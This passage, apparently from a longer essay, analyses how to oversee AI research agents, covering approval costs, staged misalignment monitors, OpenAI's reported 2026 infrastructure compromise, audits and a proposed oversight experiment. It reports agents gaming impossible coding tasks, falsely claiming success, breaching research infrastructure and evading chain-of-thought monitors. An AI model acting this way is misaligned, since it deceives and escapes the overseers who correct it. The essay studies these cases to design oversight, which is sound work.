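Checking limits is often a better use of half an hour than reviewing an individual run. The weak-to-strong study had enough agent time for about 400 two-hour runs. If each had a 2% chance of causing a $200 loss, reviewing them one by one would make no sense. But a single check of the sandbox, with a 60% chance of spotting the flaw behind those losses, would save an average of $960. This assumes that the losses have a common cause that a limit can block, such as write access to a shared disk.

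The weakest part of the rule is $h$, since nobody knows the chance of an accident that has never happened. For a $200 loss, a bad guess hardly matters. For a $100 million loss with an estimated chance of one in 100,000, the review is again worth $600, but if the estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction, the right figure is $60 or $6,000. A company is probably better off deciding such cases by how bad the worst outcome would be. It also has to count losses to other people, which a manager with a research budget may overlook.

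### Users who stopped approving each step

The rule also assumes that reviewers pay attention, which is hard when an agent asks for approval dozens of times an hour. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used millions of interactions to study how people supervise agents. Many were with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which asks users to approve each action unless they turn on automatic approval for everything.

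New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. jc-aiwiki, an online wiki that summarises the study, lists the rates as 5% for people who had used it for about ten sessions and around 9% for experienced users.

People who grant agents more freedom also step in more, probably because they have moved from approving actions in advance to monitoring them. Someone who approves every command has little reason to interrupt, because refusing the next command has the same effect.

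The agent also paused on its own to ask for clarification, and on the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These questions are a form of prior approval that takes up a person's time only when the agent is unsure, but they don't help when the agent is confidently wrong.

Anthropic concluded that policymakers should make sure people can intervene, rather than impose rigid controls. The company sells the agent, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The study measured users' behavior, not how much damage they prevented, so it can't show that the experienced users were right to relax. Anthropic acknowledges that some of them may simply have changed an inconvenient default setting. People who dislike giving an agent freedom may also stop using it before they count as experienced.

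Most uninterrupted stretches of work were also short, with a median of 45 seconds, although the longest nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. A person who checks in after 45 seconds can reasonably skip prior approval, but doing so would be riskier with an agent that works through the night.

Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of the actions they are asked about. Users may be approving without reading, and critics often treat figures like this as proof that they are, but careful review can produce a similar rate. If 2% of requests are harmful, a careful reviewer who catches 60% of them and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest will approve about 94% of all requests.

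A company can measure how attentive its reviewers are by slipping in requests it knows are harmful and counting how many they refuse. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags. If the reviewers catch only 5% of the harmful requests, the $600 review in the earlier example is worth $50, and the company should either ask them less often or stop relying on them.

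### Experiments that nobody can undo

Monitoring can replace prior approval only if stopping the work limits the damage. If monitoring would already prevent a share $m$ of the loss, a review beforehand is worth only:

$$h \times L \times d \times (1-m)$$

Suppose an agent's mistake does damage evenly over ten hours and someone stops it after one. Then $m$ is 0.9, and a review that would otherwise be worth $600 is worth $60, less than it costs. If the damage happens all at once, $m$ is zero and the review is worth the full $600. Irreversible steps, such as releasing a chemical or publishing a secret, therefore need stricter treatment than deleting a file that can be restored from a good backup with an hour's work, even when the chance of an accident is the same.

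Physical laboratories have more of these steps. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory that scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature*. A user asks in ordinary language for a molecular biology experiment, and AI agents plan it and run the instruments. In one demonstration, the laboratory stored a digital message in DNA and read it back.

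That demonstration involved more than 20 instruments and over 9,300 hardware steps, too many for anyone to usefully approve one at a time. AutoDNA instead runs the instrument code in a simulation first, which can catch mistakes such as taking a measurement before the sample is in the machine.

The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks objected that people are "not in the loop" once an experiment has started and can't keep track of it. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated safety plan, with steps that require a person's authorisation and a way to monitor and pause experiments.

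A pause button would be enough for many faults, such as a jammed robot, which can usually wait for someone to respond. The A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots and an AI agent search for new materials, alerts a graduate student when something goes wrong. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the student can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem.

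But this kind of alarm goes off when an experiment fails, and the most dangerous experiment in a biology laboratory may be one that works. If the machines made a harmful sequence exactly as requested, neither the cameras nor AutoDNA's simulation would show anything unusual. James Zou, who wrote a commentary accompanying the *Nature* paper, therefore called for screening proposed experiments before anyone runs them. Turner adds that laboratories should control access and record who authorised what.

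The case for approval is also stronger here because it would add little delay. People still had to prepare AutoDNA's reagents and refill its supplies, and they could approve the experiment at the same time. A laboratory could approve a whole class of routine work once, such as copying sequences from an agreed list, and require a person's signature only for requests outside that class.

The demonstrations used only DNA and RNA, with no cells or animals, and people stepped in when equipment failed and interpreted some of the results. Turner points out that the paper doesn't show that a novice could do dangerous work with the system, but it does show that the person who asks for an experiment no longer has to know how to carry it out. A laboratory can therefore no longer rely on its users' training to keep the wrong people away.

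### What watching costs

People work differently when someone is watching, so monitoring may constrain researchers even though they don't have to ask for approval. Ethan Bernstein observed this effect in a huge mobile phone factory in southern China and described it in *The Transparency Paradox* (2012).

The factory was designed so that managers could see every production line. Students who took jobs there for the study learned that workers had faster ways of doing their tasks and hid them whenever a manager came near. Explaining an unofficial method took time and could lead to trouble, so workers found it easier to use the official one until the manager left.

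Bernstein then had curtains put up around four of 32 lines, chosen at random. The lines behind the curtains produced roughly 10 to 15% more defect-free units per hour, and the improvement lasted. Workers could try things out and correct small problems without having to think about how they looked to observers.

Bernstein's study covered only four assembly lines, and assembling electronics is very different from research. The curtains also hid only the workers' methods, and managers still had the output figures.

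An overseer can read an agent's log without interrupting its work. But if the overseer steps in whenever something looks odd, the agent will lose experiments that are unusual but sensible. The overseer should therefore decide beforehand which signs justify an interruption, such as an attempt to reach a forbidden network, and leave strange-looking methods alone.

### Why unauthorised research is a poor model for agents

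Some employees go further than Bernstein's workers and run whole projects in secret, which managers call bootlegging. David Packard, co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, described one case in *The HP Way* (1995). He had told an engineer, Chuck House, to stop work on a display monitor, but House carried on and got it into production. The company sold more than 17,000 of them, and Packard later gave House a medal for defiance.

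Companies don't celebrate secret projects that failed, so such stories make bootlegging look better than it is. *Going Underground* (Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal, 2014) studied bootlegging more systematically among research staff in a large firm. People who did more of it also had more innovative results. The link was stronger in units that were innovative and where colleagues also bootlegged. It reversed for people who increased their bootlegging while the firm was making its research process more formal.

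They argue that secrecy lets people explore unfamiliar areas and delays judgement until an idea is ready, which is much the same benefit as in Manso's theory. They also tried to rule out that successful researchers simply have more room to bootleg, but a survey can only partly do this.

A firm might reasonably look the other way when a trusted engineer does this. It would be a mistake to do so with agents.

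House risked his job over the monitor, so he had good reason to continue only if he believed in it. Human bootleggers generally face this risk, which filters out many weak ideas before they use any of the firm's money. An agent has no job to lose, so an unauthorised project is no sign that it has an unusually good idea.

The amount of work at stake also differs. An engineer who spends two spare hours a week on a secret project works on it for about 100 hours a year. The nine agents in the weak-to-strong study worked a total of about 800 hours in five days.

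Tolerating some unauthorised activity would also make monitoring much harder, because the monitor would have to judge whether a project is worthwhile, not just recognise that an agent has gone outside its limits. Models are still rather bad at judging research proposals.

A company can get most of the benefit of unauthorised exploration by authorising it. It could let each agent spend a tenth of its budget on any idea it chooses, inside the same sandbox, with no report due until that money is spent. Employees explore ideas without permission partly because asking is slow and embarrassing. A company can give agents permission in one line of instructions, without setting up the separate exploratory units that firms use for people.

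### What restrictions cost OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to limit research already under way after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The incident also involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On July 20, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code for training, and later restored it with many more restrictions.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work to decide whether it could resume, giving safety and alignment research priority for the new environments. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August.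 OpenAI wrote that the new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, one large run restarted on August 28, while some smaller ones remained paused.

The effect of a separate restriction was easier to measure. On August 7, early evidence suggested that OpenAI's new model, Astra, might be capable of very serious cyberattacks, so the company moved all work on it to more secure environments. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

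These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of that computing, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes the computing as having moved rather than stopped.

The 2% figure doesn't measure how much research OpenAI lost to the restriction, because a processor that runs a less important experiment on an older model is just as busy as before. If the replacement work was half as valuable, the loss was several times larger than 2%, but OpenAI didn't measure that value. The baseline was also unusual, because most of the Astra computing between July 20 and August 6 had gone to testing the new security measures.

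Restricting one model doesn't remove the risk if researchers can move a dangerous experiment to a model with looser rules. OpenAI partly dealt with this by applying its strictest safeguards to all work related to cyberattacks, regardless of the model used.

OpenAI lost so much research time in July largely because it introduced the limits late. It couldn't yet tell safe work from unsafe work, so it had to stop both and then rebuild the environments while researchers waited. A company that builds the same limits before its agents need them still has to do the engineering, but its researchers don't sit idle for two weeks. The summer's delays are therefore a good reason to build such limits early, but they don't show how much the limits slow research once they are in place.

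### How an alarm becomes a pause

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes monitoring with four automated layers before people respond. Small detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word. When they find something suspicious, they pass it to slower and more expensive AI investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its written reasoning and everything that led up to them.

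Monitoring needs stages because harmful sessions are rare. Suppose agents run 10,000 sessions a day and ten of them are harmful. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others raises about 109 alarms, of which only nine are real. If each alarm takes half an hour to check, checking them all takes about 54 hours of human work a day. Suppose a second reviewer first dismisses 95% of the false alarms and 10% of the real ones. About 13 alarms then reach people, who can check them in six and a half hours, and the system still catches about eight of the ten harmful sessions.

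OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects a problem. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

This default is the system's best feature. When reviewers are overloaded, prior approval delays all work, including harmless work, while an ordinary alarm lets harmful work continue. Under OpenAI's rule, an overloaded team pauses a few runs unnecessarily and other work continues. But the rule depends on people following it, and a team that has seen forty false alarms in a week may start to judge the next one false without checking it carefully.

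The company puts the cost of monitoring at roughly 20% of the cost of the inference (the computing that models use to produce text) being monitored. At that rate, monitoring the median researcher's $600 of agent time a day would add about $120. That is a little more than the cost of one hour of a researcher's time, and an hour is too short for anyone to read a day of several agents' work.

Monitoring can only catch problems in the runs it covers. Before the incident, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal use and its most advanced training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. In August it began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as its Sol class. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools, even outside training and evaluations.

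Even when a run is covered, the monitors may not catch everything. They rely partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research, some of it from Anthropic, has shown that this text isn't always an accurate account of what a model is trying to do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. But eWeek reports that Astra has become better at controlling what appears in its reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions.

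Even an alarm that works may come too late. If the alert and the decision each take half an hour, an agent could carry on for an hour after the monitor first detects a problem. Losing an hour's work on a training run usually does little harm, but an agent can send a stolen file out of the company in seconds. To guard against such fast leaks, OpenAI designed its new network limits to stop an agent that breaks out of one part of the system from reaching the internet or other internal networks, whether or not anyone has noticed.

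## Where the comparison with human researchers fails

Most of the evidence on pay, gates, portfolios and review comes from people. Applying it to AI agents relies on an argument by analogy: practices that improved human research will improve agents' work, because the two are alike in the ways that matter. The argument has four premises:

- Researchers respond to pay, career prospects and the fear of dismissal.
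- A company can hold someone responsible for the work.
- Researchers make errors that an experienced manager will recognise.
- Stopping a project costs morale and knowledge, and nobody can run the same project twice.

Some practices don't depend on all of these conditions. In Nelson's air force example, a second prototype saves money whether people or agents build it. But contracts that tolerate failure work only if researchers respond to rewards, and review works only if reviewers recognise errors.

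### What tolerance for failure could mean for an agent

Manso's best contract for exploration pays only for later success. An AI agent has no salary, career or fear of dismissal, so such a contract seems unable to motivate it.

One reply is that training takes the place of pay. After reinforcement learning, an agent starts work with habits formed by past rewards, and its instructions give it a new score to pursue. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. The agents in Arcadia's runs also pursued high scores, though they had no jobs to lose.

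Training is still a poor substitute for a contract, because the manager of a research project rarely controls how the agent is trained. A firm can offer an employee new terms tomorrow, but a manager usually gets a model that another team finished training months ago. Promising a reward next year also gives little incentive to an agent that won't remember the promise.

A manager can make tolerance more mechanical by fixing in advance how many runs each idea gets. Suppose a sound idea shows an improvement in only 20% of runs because most settings don't suit it. A rule that drops ideas after one bad run will discard 80% of such ideas. Allowing five runs reduces that to 33%, and allowing ten reduces it to 11%. Ten runs at $44 each cost $440.

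*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a system called Station with a similar rule. A supervising model keeps each agent on its approved direction for at least 60 ticks, the system's unit of time, and may not suggest topics or changes to the code. Unlike Manso's contract, which protects a researcher from an impatient employer, this rule keeps the agent itself from giving up on an idea too soon. The rule might have helped the TabPFN agent, which dropped its ideas too quickly. But agents in the weak-to-strong study sometimes kept working on failing ideas, so a minimum term should end early if the idea fails a decisive test.

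The manager can also tell agents that a well-supported report of failure counts as finished work. Kirgis and colleagues' agents didn't have this option because they had to submit a paper. Such an instruction is easy to give, although it may not fully overcome habits from training that rewarded only success.

### Who answers for an agent's work

An agent can report on its decisions but can't bear their consequences, and accountability requires both. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) argue that people are morally responsible for an action only if they caused it, had a duty concerning it and can make moral choices. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop causes the damage, but we hold the parent responsible. Resnik and colleagues see too little evidence that current agents understand moral duties or have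 any motivation of their own to follow them, though they acknowledge that some philosophers set a lower standard.

A faulty agent has been compared to a faulty fuel pump, which a mechanic repairs or replaces without blaming it. Repair has an advantage over discipline because a company can apply one correction to every copy of a model, while a warning to one employee may change only that employee. However, the original fault will also have affected every copy.

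A scientist who uses an agent must still oversee it carefully, disclose what it contributed, and answer for the research after publication, even if the agent invented data. Resnik and colleagues admit that this may seem harsh, since universities don't usually hold a lead scientist fully responsible for a student's misconduct. But an agent, unlike a student, can't answer for misconduct, so excusing the scientist would leave nobody responsible. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research* reports similar worries about a "responsibility gap", particularly in medicine.

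American federal rules allow a finding of misconduct against a scientist who was reckless, even without intent. Resnik and colleagues think using AI to conduct research without reviewing the output would be reckless. They want clearer guidance on where negligence ends and recklessness begins. That guidance would matter a great deal to someone who reviewed a tenth of an agent's output.

The harder problem is that people can be formally responsible for work they don't understand. Resnik and colleagues recommend treating an agent like a graduate student, but a professor can read most of what one student writes, while nobody can read everything that nine agents produce in 800 hours. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks "and I realize I have no idea what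 I've been up to anymore". It also quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code.

Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless, and propose a test of comprehension. Independent auditors would choose an important piece of work, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how the company trains a model. The people responsible would then explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. Together, they would need to understand the design, how the code behaves and the process thoroughly, and the findings well. They would not have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since often nobody can. If they failed, they would pause the work and any release that depended on it until they had fixed the problem. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authorisation to release anything.

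Auditors could find a widespread problem from a small sample. If staff don't understand 20% of a unit's work, a random sample of 15 pieces has a 96% chance of including at least one that they can't explain. If they don't understand 1% of it, the chance is only 14%, so audits are much better at catching a general decline than a rare lapse.

The proposal is untested at AI companies, and people who understand an experiment can still be wrong about it. But Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. If that holds for AI research, the prospect of an audit could improve even work that is never audited.

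In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31 to monitor model safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

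These commitments would give outsiders a team and a committee to question when something goes wrong. One purpose of the controls is to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, the kind of trouble OpenAI had in the summer. False research results are a different problem, and an auditor could approve a company's controls without asking whether anyone understands its experiments. So before agents start a piece of research, the company should also name a person to answer for it. Otherwise it may end up choosing that person after something has gone wrong.

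### Errors that managers may not recognise

Experienced managers know how research usually goes wrong, and much of that knowledge applies to agents. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had agents carry out complete social science studies, and experts classified the failures. Among the 72 failed runs without human checks, 51 had a main fault that any economics professor would recognise, such as a question the data couldn't answer or a conclusion that didn't match the results. In the other 21, the agents had made up references or other facts. Human researchers rarely invent references, but a program can check whether a reference exists.

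This sample can include only errors that the experts noticed. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, expect some of the errors that experts miss to be quite unlike human ones. In their example, an agent writes a test of whether a model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test may see the name and behave well. The mistake takes seconds to fix, but a reviewer who has never seen a person make it may not think to look for it.

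They also argue that training makes the remaining errors harder to find, because developers train models to produce work that people approve of. Suppose an agent would make 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 80. Training removes 90% of the errors that reviewers would catch and none of the others, leaving 8 that they would catch and 20 that they would miss. The total falls from 100 to 28, but the share that reviewers catch also falls, from 80% to 29%. A manager who counts the errors found will see a 90% drop, although the number that get through hasn't changed. If agents then produce five times as much work, five times as many errors will get through.

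Errors that agents share are especially dangerous when someone combines many results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is not scheming but all rest on the same assumption. Suppose the chance of scheming was 20% beforehand, and a paper would be reassuring 90% of the time if the model were not scheming and 50% if it were. Ten independent reassuring papers would lower the chance to about 0.07%. If the papers are all right or wrong together, they provide only as much evidence as one paper, and the chance is still 12%.

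People share mistaken assumptions too. As Bowkis and colleagues note, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Most research can recover from shared errors in this way. But a company that has a powerful model and wrongly concludes that it is safe may discover the error only after releasing the model.

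This argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how many unfamiliar errors agents make. Companies could test their reviewers with planted errors, including odd ones like the file name, just as they can with planted harmful requests. Experience with human researchers is probably enough for supervising small experiments that someone will repeat anyway, but it is a weak basis for trusting a safety assessment that nobody can test in advance.

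### Projects that can be stopped, copied and rerun

In other ways agents are easier to oversee than people. When a firm cancels a human project, the team may be discouraged, and people who leave take knowledge with them. An agent's morale doesn't suffer, and the company can save the agent's code, notes and conversation for another agent. But the person who proposed the project may be as attached to it as they would be if people were doing the work.

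A company can also repeat the whole project. Studies with human analysts show why this is useful. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes how 73 teams tested one hypothesis about social policy on the same data and disagreed even about the direction of the effect. In another study, 164 finance teams, more than most firms could pay to check one result, tested six hypotheses about market quality, and their answers varied by about as much as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis.

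*When AI Analysts Disagree* had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses using ten years of trading data for one fund. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran a similar test on three datasets and found that agents also reached conflicting conclusions. They traced the differences to specific choices, such as how an agent prepared the data, which varied with the model and its assigned persona. By comparing several agents' analyses, an overseer can therefore learn whether a result depends on one debatable choice, which is hard to see from a single report.

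If a company reruns a project with 150 agents and gets a range of answers, someone can publish the most convenient one, so the company should decide beforehand how to combine them. Agreement among copies of one model is also weaker evidence than it seems. And an agent may be recalling published results instead of analysing the data afresh. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) reran published finance studies with models that had probably seen most of the papers in training, and could not distinguish recall from independent analysis.

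Another advantage is that a computer can log every command an agent runs, whereas a human researcher's notebook leaves out most of the working day. But outsiders seldom see these logs. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 research systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that code had been released for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%. A company that keeps full logs for its own use should give its auditors access to them.

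### A randomised comparison of oversight

Agents can repeat a project, so a laboratory could test forms of oversight directly instead of relying on surveys of firms that chose their own methods. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that empirical research has only begun to explore how people actually oversee AI systems.

The experiment by Zhu and colleagues is a useful precedent. In 100 runs, agents worked without human checks and wrote their own code for handling data. In another 100, fixed programs handled the data, and a person approved the question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the decision to publish. Failures fell from 72% to 16%. A smaller experiment then separated the two changes, with 20 runs in each cell:

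| Failure rate | Human approval | No human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs handle the data | 20% | 35% |
| Agents write the data code | 45% | 70% |

Averaged over both rows, the failure rate was 52.5% without human approval and 32.5% with it. With so few runs, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points, so chance could explain the difference.

The scoring also favoured human approval. When a person refused to publish a flawed study, Zhu and colleagues counted the run as a success. This is a reasonable way to measure how many bad studies get out, but not how many good ones a team produces. In the main experiment, 35% of the supervised runs and 69% of the others lacked a credible method for establishing cause and effect. The supervised rate was about half the other, which is a large improvement but a much smaller one than the headline figures suggest. The reviewers weren't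 supposed to know which group a run came from, but only supervised runs could end with a refusal to publish, so a refusal could have revealed the group.

A laboratory could improve on this design by comparing five regimes:

| Regime | What a person does |
|---|---|
| Limits only | Sets a sandbox and a budget, then leaves the agent alone |
| Prior approval | Approves or refuses each experiment |
| Spending gates | Approves the initial budget and any large run |
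| Active guidance | Discusses progress at set times and can change the direction |
| Final review | Reads the finished work and can send it back once |

All five should have the same automatic checks. The last four should also get the same amount of human attention, perhaps two hours per run, so that the experiment compares ways of using that time.

The agents would work on recently completed but unpublished research problems, so the laboratory could compare their conclusions with known results. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research to compare ways of organising people and agents. Experts who don't know which regime produced the work would grade it. The laboratory would record how many sound and unsound results each regime approved, how many it stopped, how long the work took, what it cost, and whether agents broke their limits. It could also plant errors in some runs and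 ask the overseers to explain the work afterwards.

Using many problems is more important than repeating each one many times. If there are $K$ problems and each regime tries each problem $n$ times, the standard error of the difference between two regimes is roughly:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{Kn}}$$

Here $\tau$ measures how much the benefit of one regime over the other varies between problems, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between runs on the same problem. Running each problem more times shrinks only the second term. Suppose about 30% of results are unsound and $\tau$ is 15 percentage points. With 150 runs per regime, the standard error is 6 points if 30 problems are tried five times each, but 8.5 points if five problems are tried 30 times each. The first design has about a 70% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points, and the second has about a 40% chance.

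The full experiment would need 750 runs. They would cost about $210,000 at TasteVal's $282 per run, or $2.25 million if each run had the $3,000 model budget of a shadow evaluation. Overseers would work 1,200 hours, which would add $120,000 at $100 an hour. The experts' grading would cost extra.

Several things could distort the results:

- **Learning by overseers:** someone who has seen a problem once will supervise it better the next time. With 20 overseers, each could see every problem exactly once and rotate between regimes.
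- **Wording:** agents need different instructions under each regime, and the wording itself could change their work. The laboratory could try several versions of each.
- **Leaks:** agents must not see other runs, and graders must not see records that reveal the regime.
- **Model changes:** a company may update a model halfway through, so all the regimes should run at the same time on one fixed version.
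- **Unusual attention:** people in an experiment may supervise more carefully than they would on an ordinary Tuesday with forty requests waiting.

A firm could hardly do this with employees. It would have to pay 750 teams to work on problems whose answers it already had, and no team could forget a problem before trying it again under another regime. Even with agents, the laboratory can't copy the overseers, so human time limits how often it can repeat the experiment. The laboratory would need to do so fairly regularly, because the best regime for one model may be wrong for its successor.

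### Guiding the work or reviewing it afterwards

The most useful comparison would probably be between active guidance and final review. People who guide the work can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. If a project depends on five decisions in a row and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets all five right 59% of the time. A guide who catches and corrects 60% of the wrong decisions as they happen would raise that to 82%. A final reviewer who catches 60% of the flawed projects and has the agent start again once would raise it from 59% to 74%, or to 78% if the agent can start again as often as necessary.

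Guidance therefore loses much of its advantage when projects are easy to rerun, and it takes five checks where a final review takes one. But this argument assumes that a reviewer can spot a bad early decision in a finished project as easily as when the agent made it, which is unlikely if the final report omits the decision.

Guidance also helps people keep enough understanding to judge the result. Resnik and colleagues prefer to involve people early and at crucial decisions, and consider a human audit at the end less than ideal. In *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, Leonel, Du and Eyal (2026) similarly ask how people can remain meaningfully engaged rather than just present. A company that uses people only as final reviewers may also come to see them mainly as a delay and be tempted to remove them.

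On the other hand, a guide can steer an agent away from a good idea, as the researchers in the weak-to-strong study might have done if they had trusted their own expectations. Guidance can also turn into constant requests for approval, and *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that people review less well when requests are too frequent or rushed. Guides also lose some independence, because someone who chose the direction will find it harder to call it a mistake later.

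*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that people cannot approve every action when agents carry out long and complex chains of them. It recommends requiring human decisions at points chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and giving more freedom to agents that prove reliable. A company should grant this freedom separately for each type of work, since OpenAI's agents were far more reliable at some tasks than at others.

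For short experiments with a trustworthy score, final review is probably enough, since a failed attempt wastes little and the agent can try again. Open-ended projects need a guide when the agent settles on a question, when it decides what evidence would count against its idea, and when it is about to abandon an approach or narrow its claim. The TabPFN agent reached the last of these points on its first day, when even a short conversation could have sent it back to look for better data. Someone other than the guide should review the finished paper.
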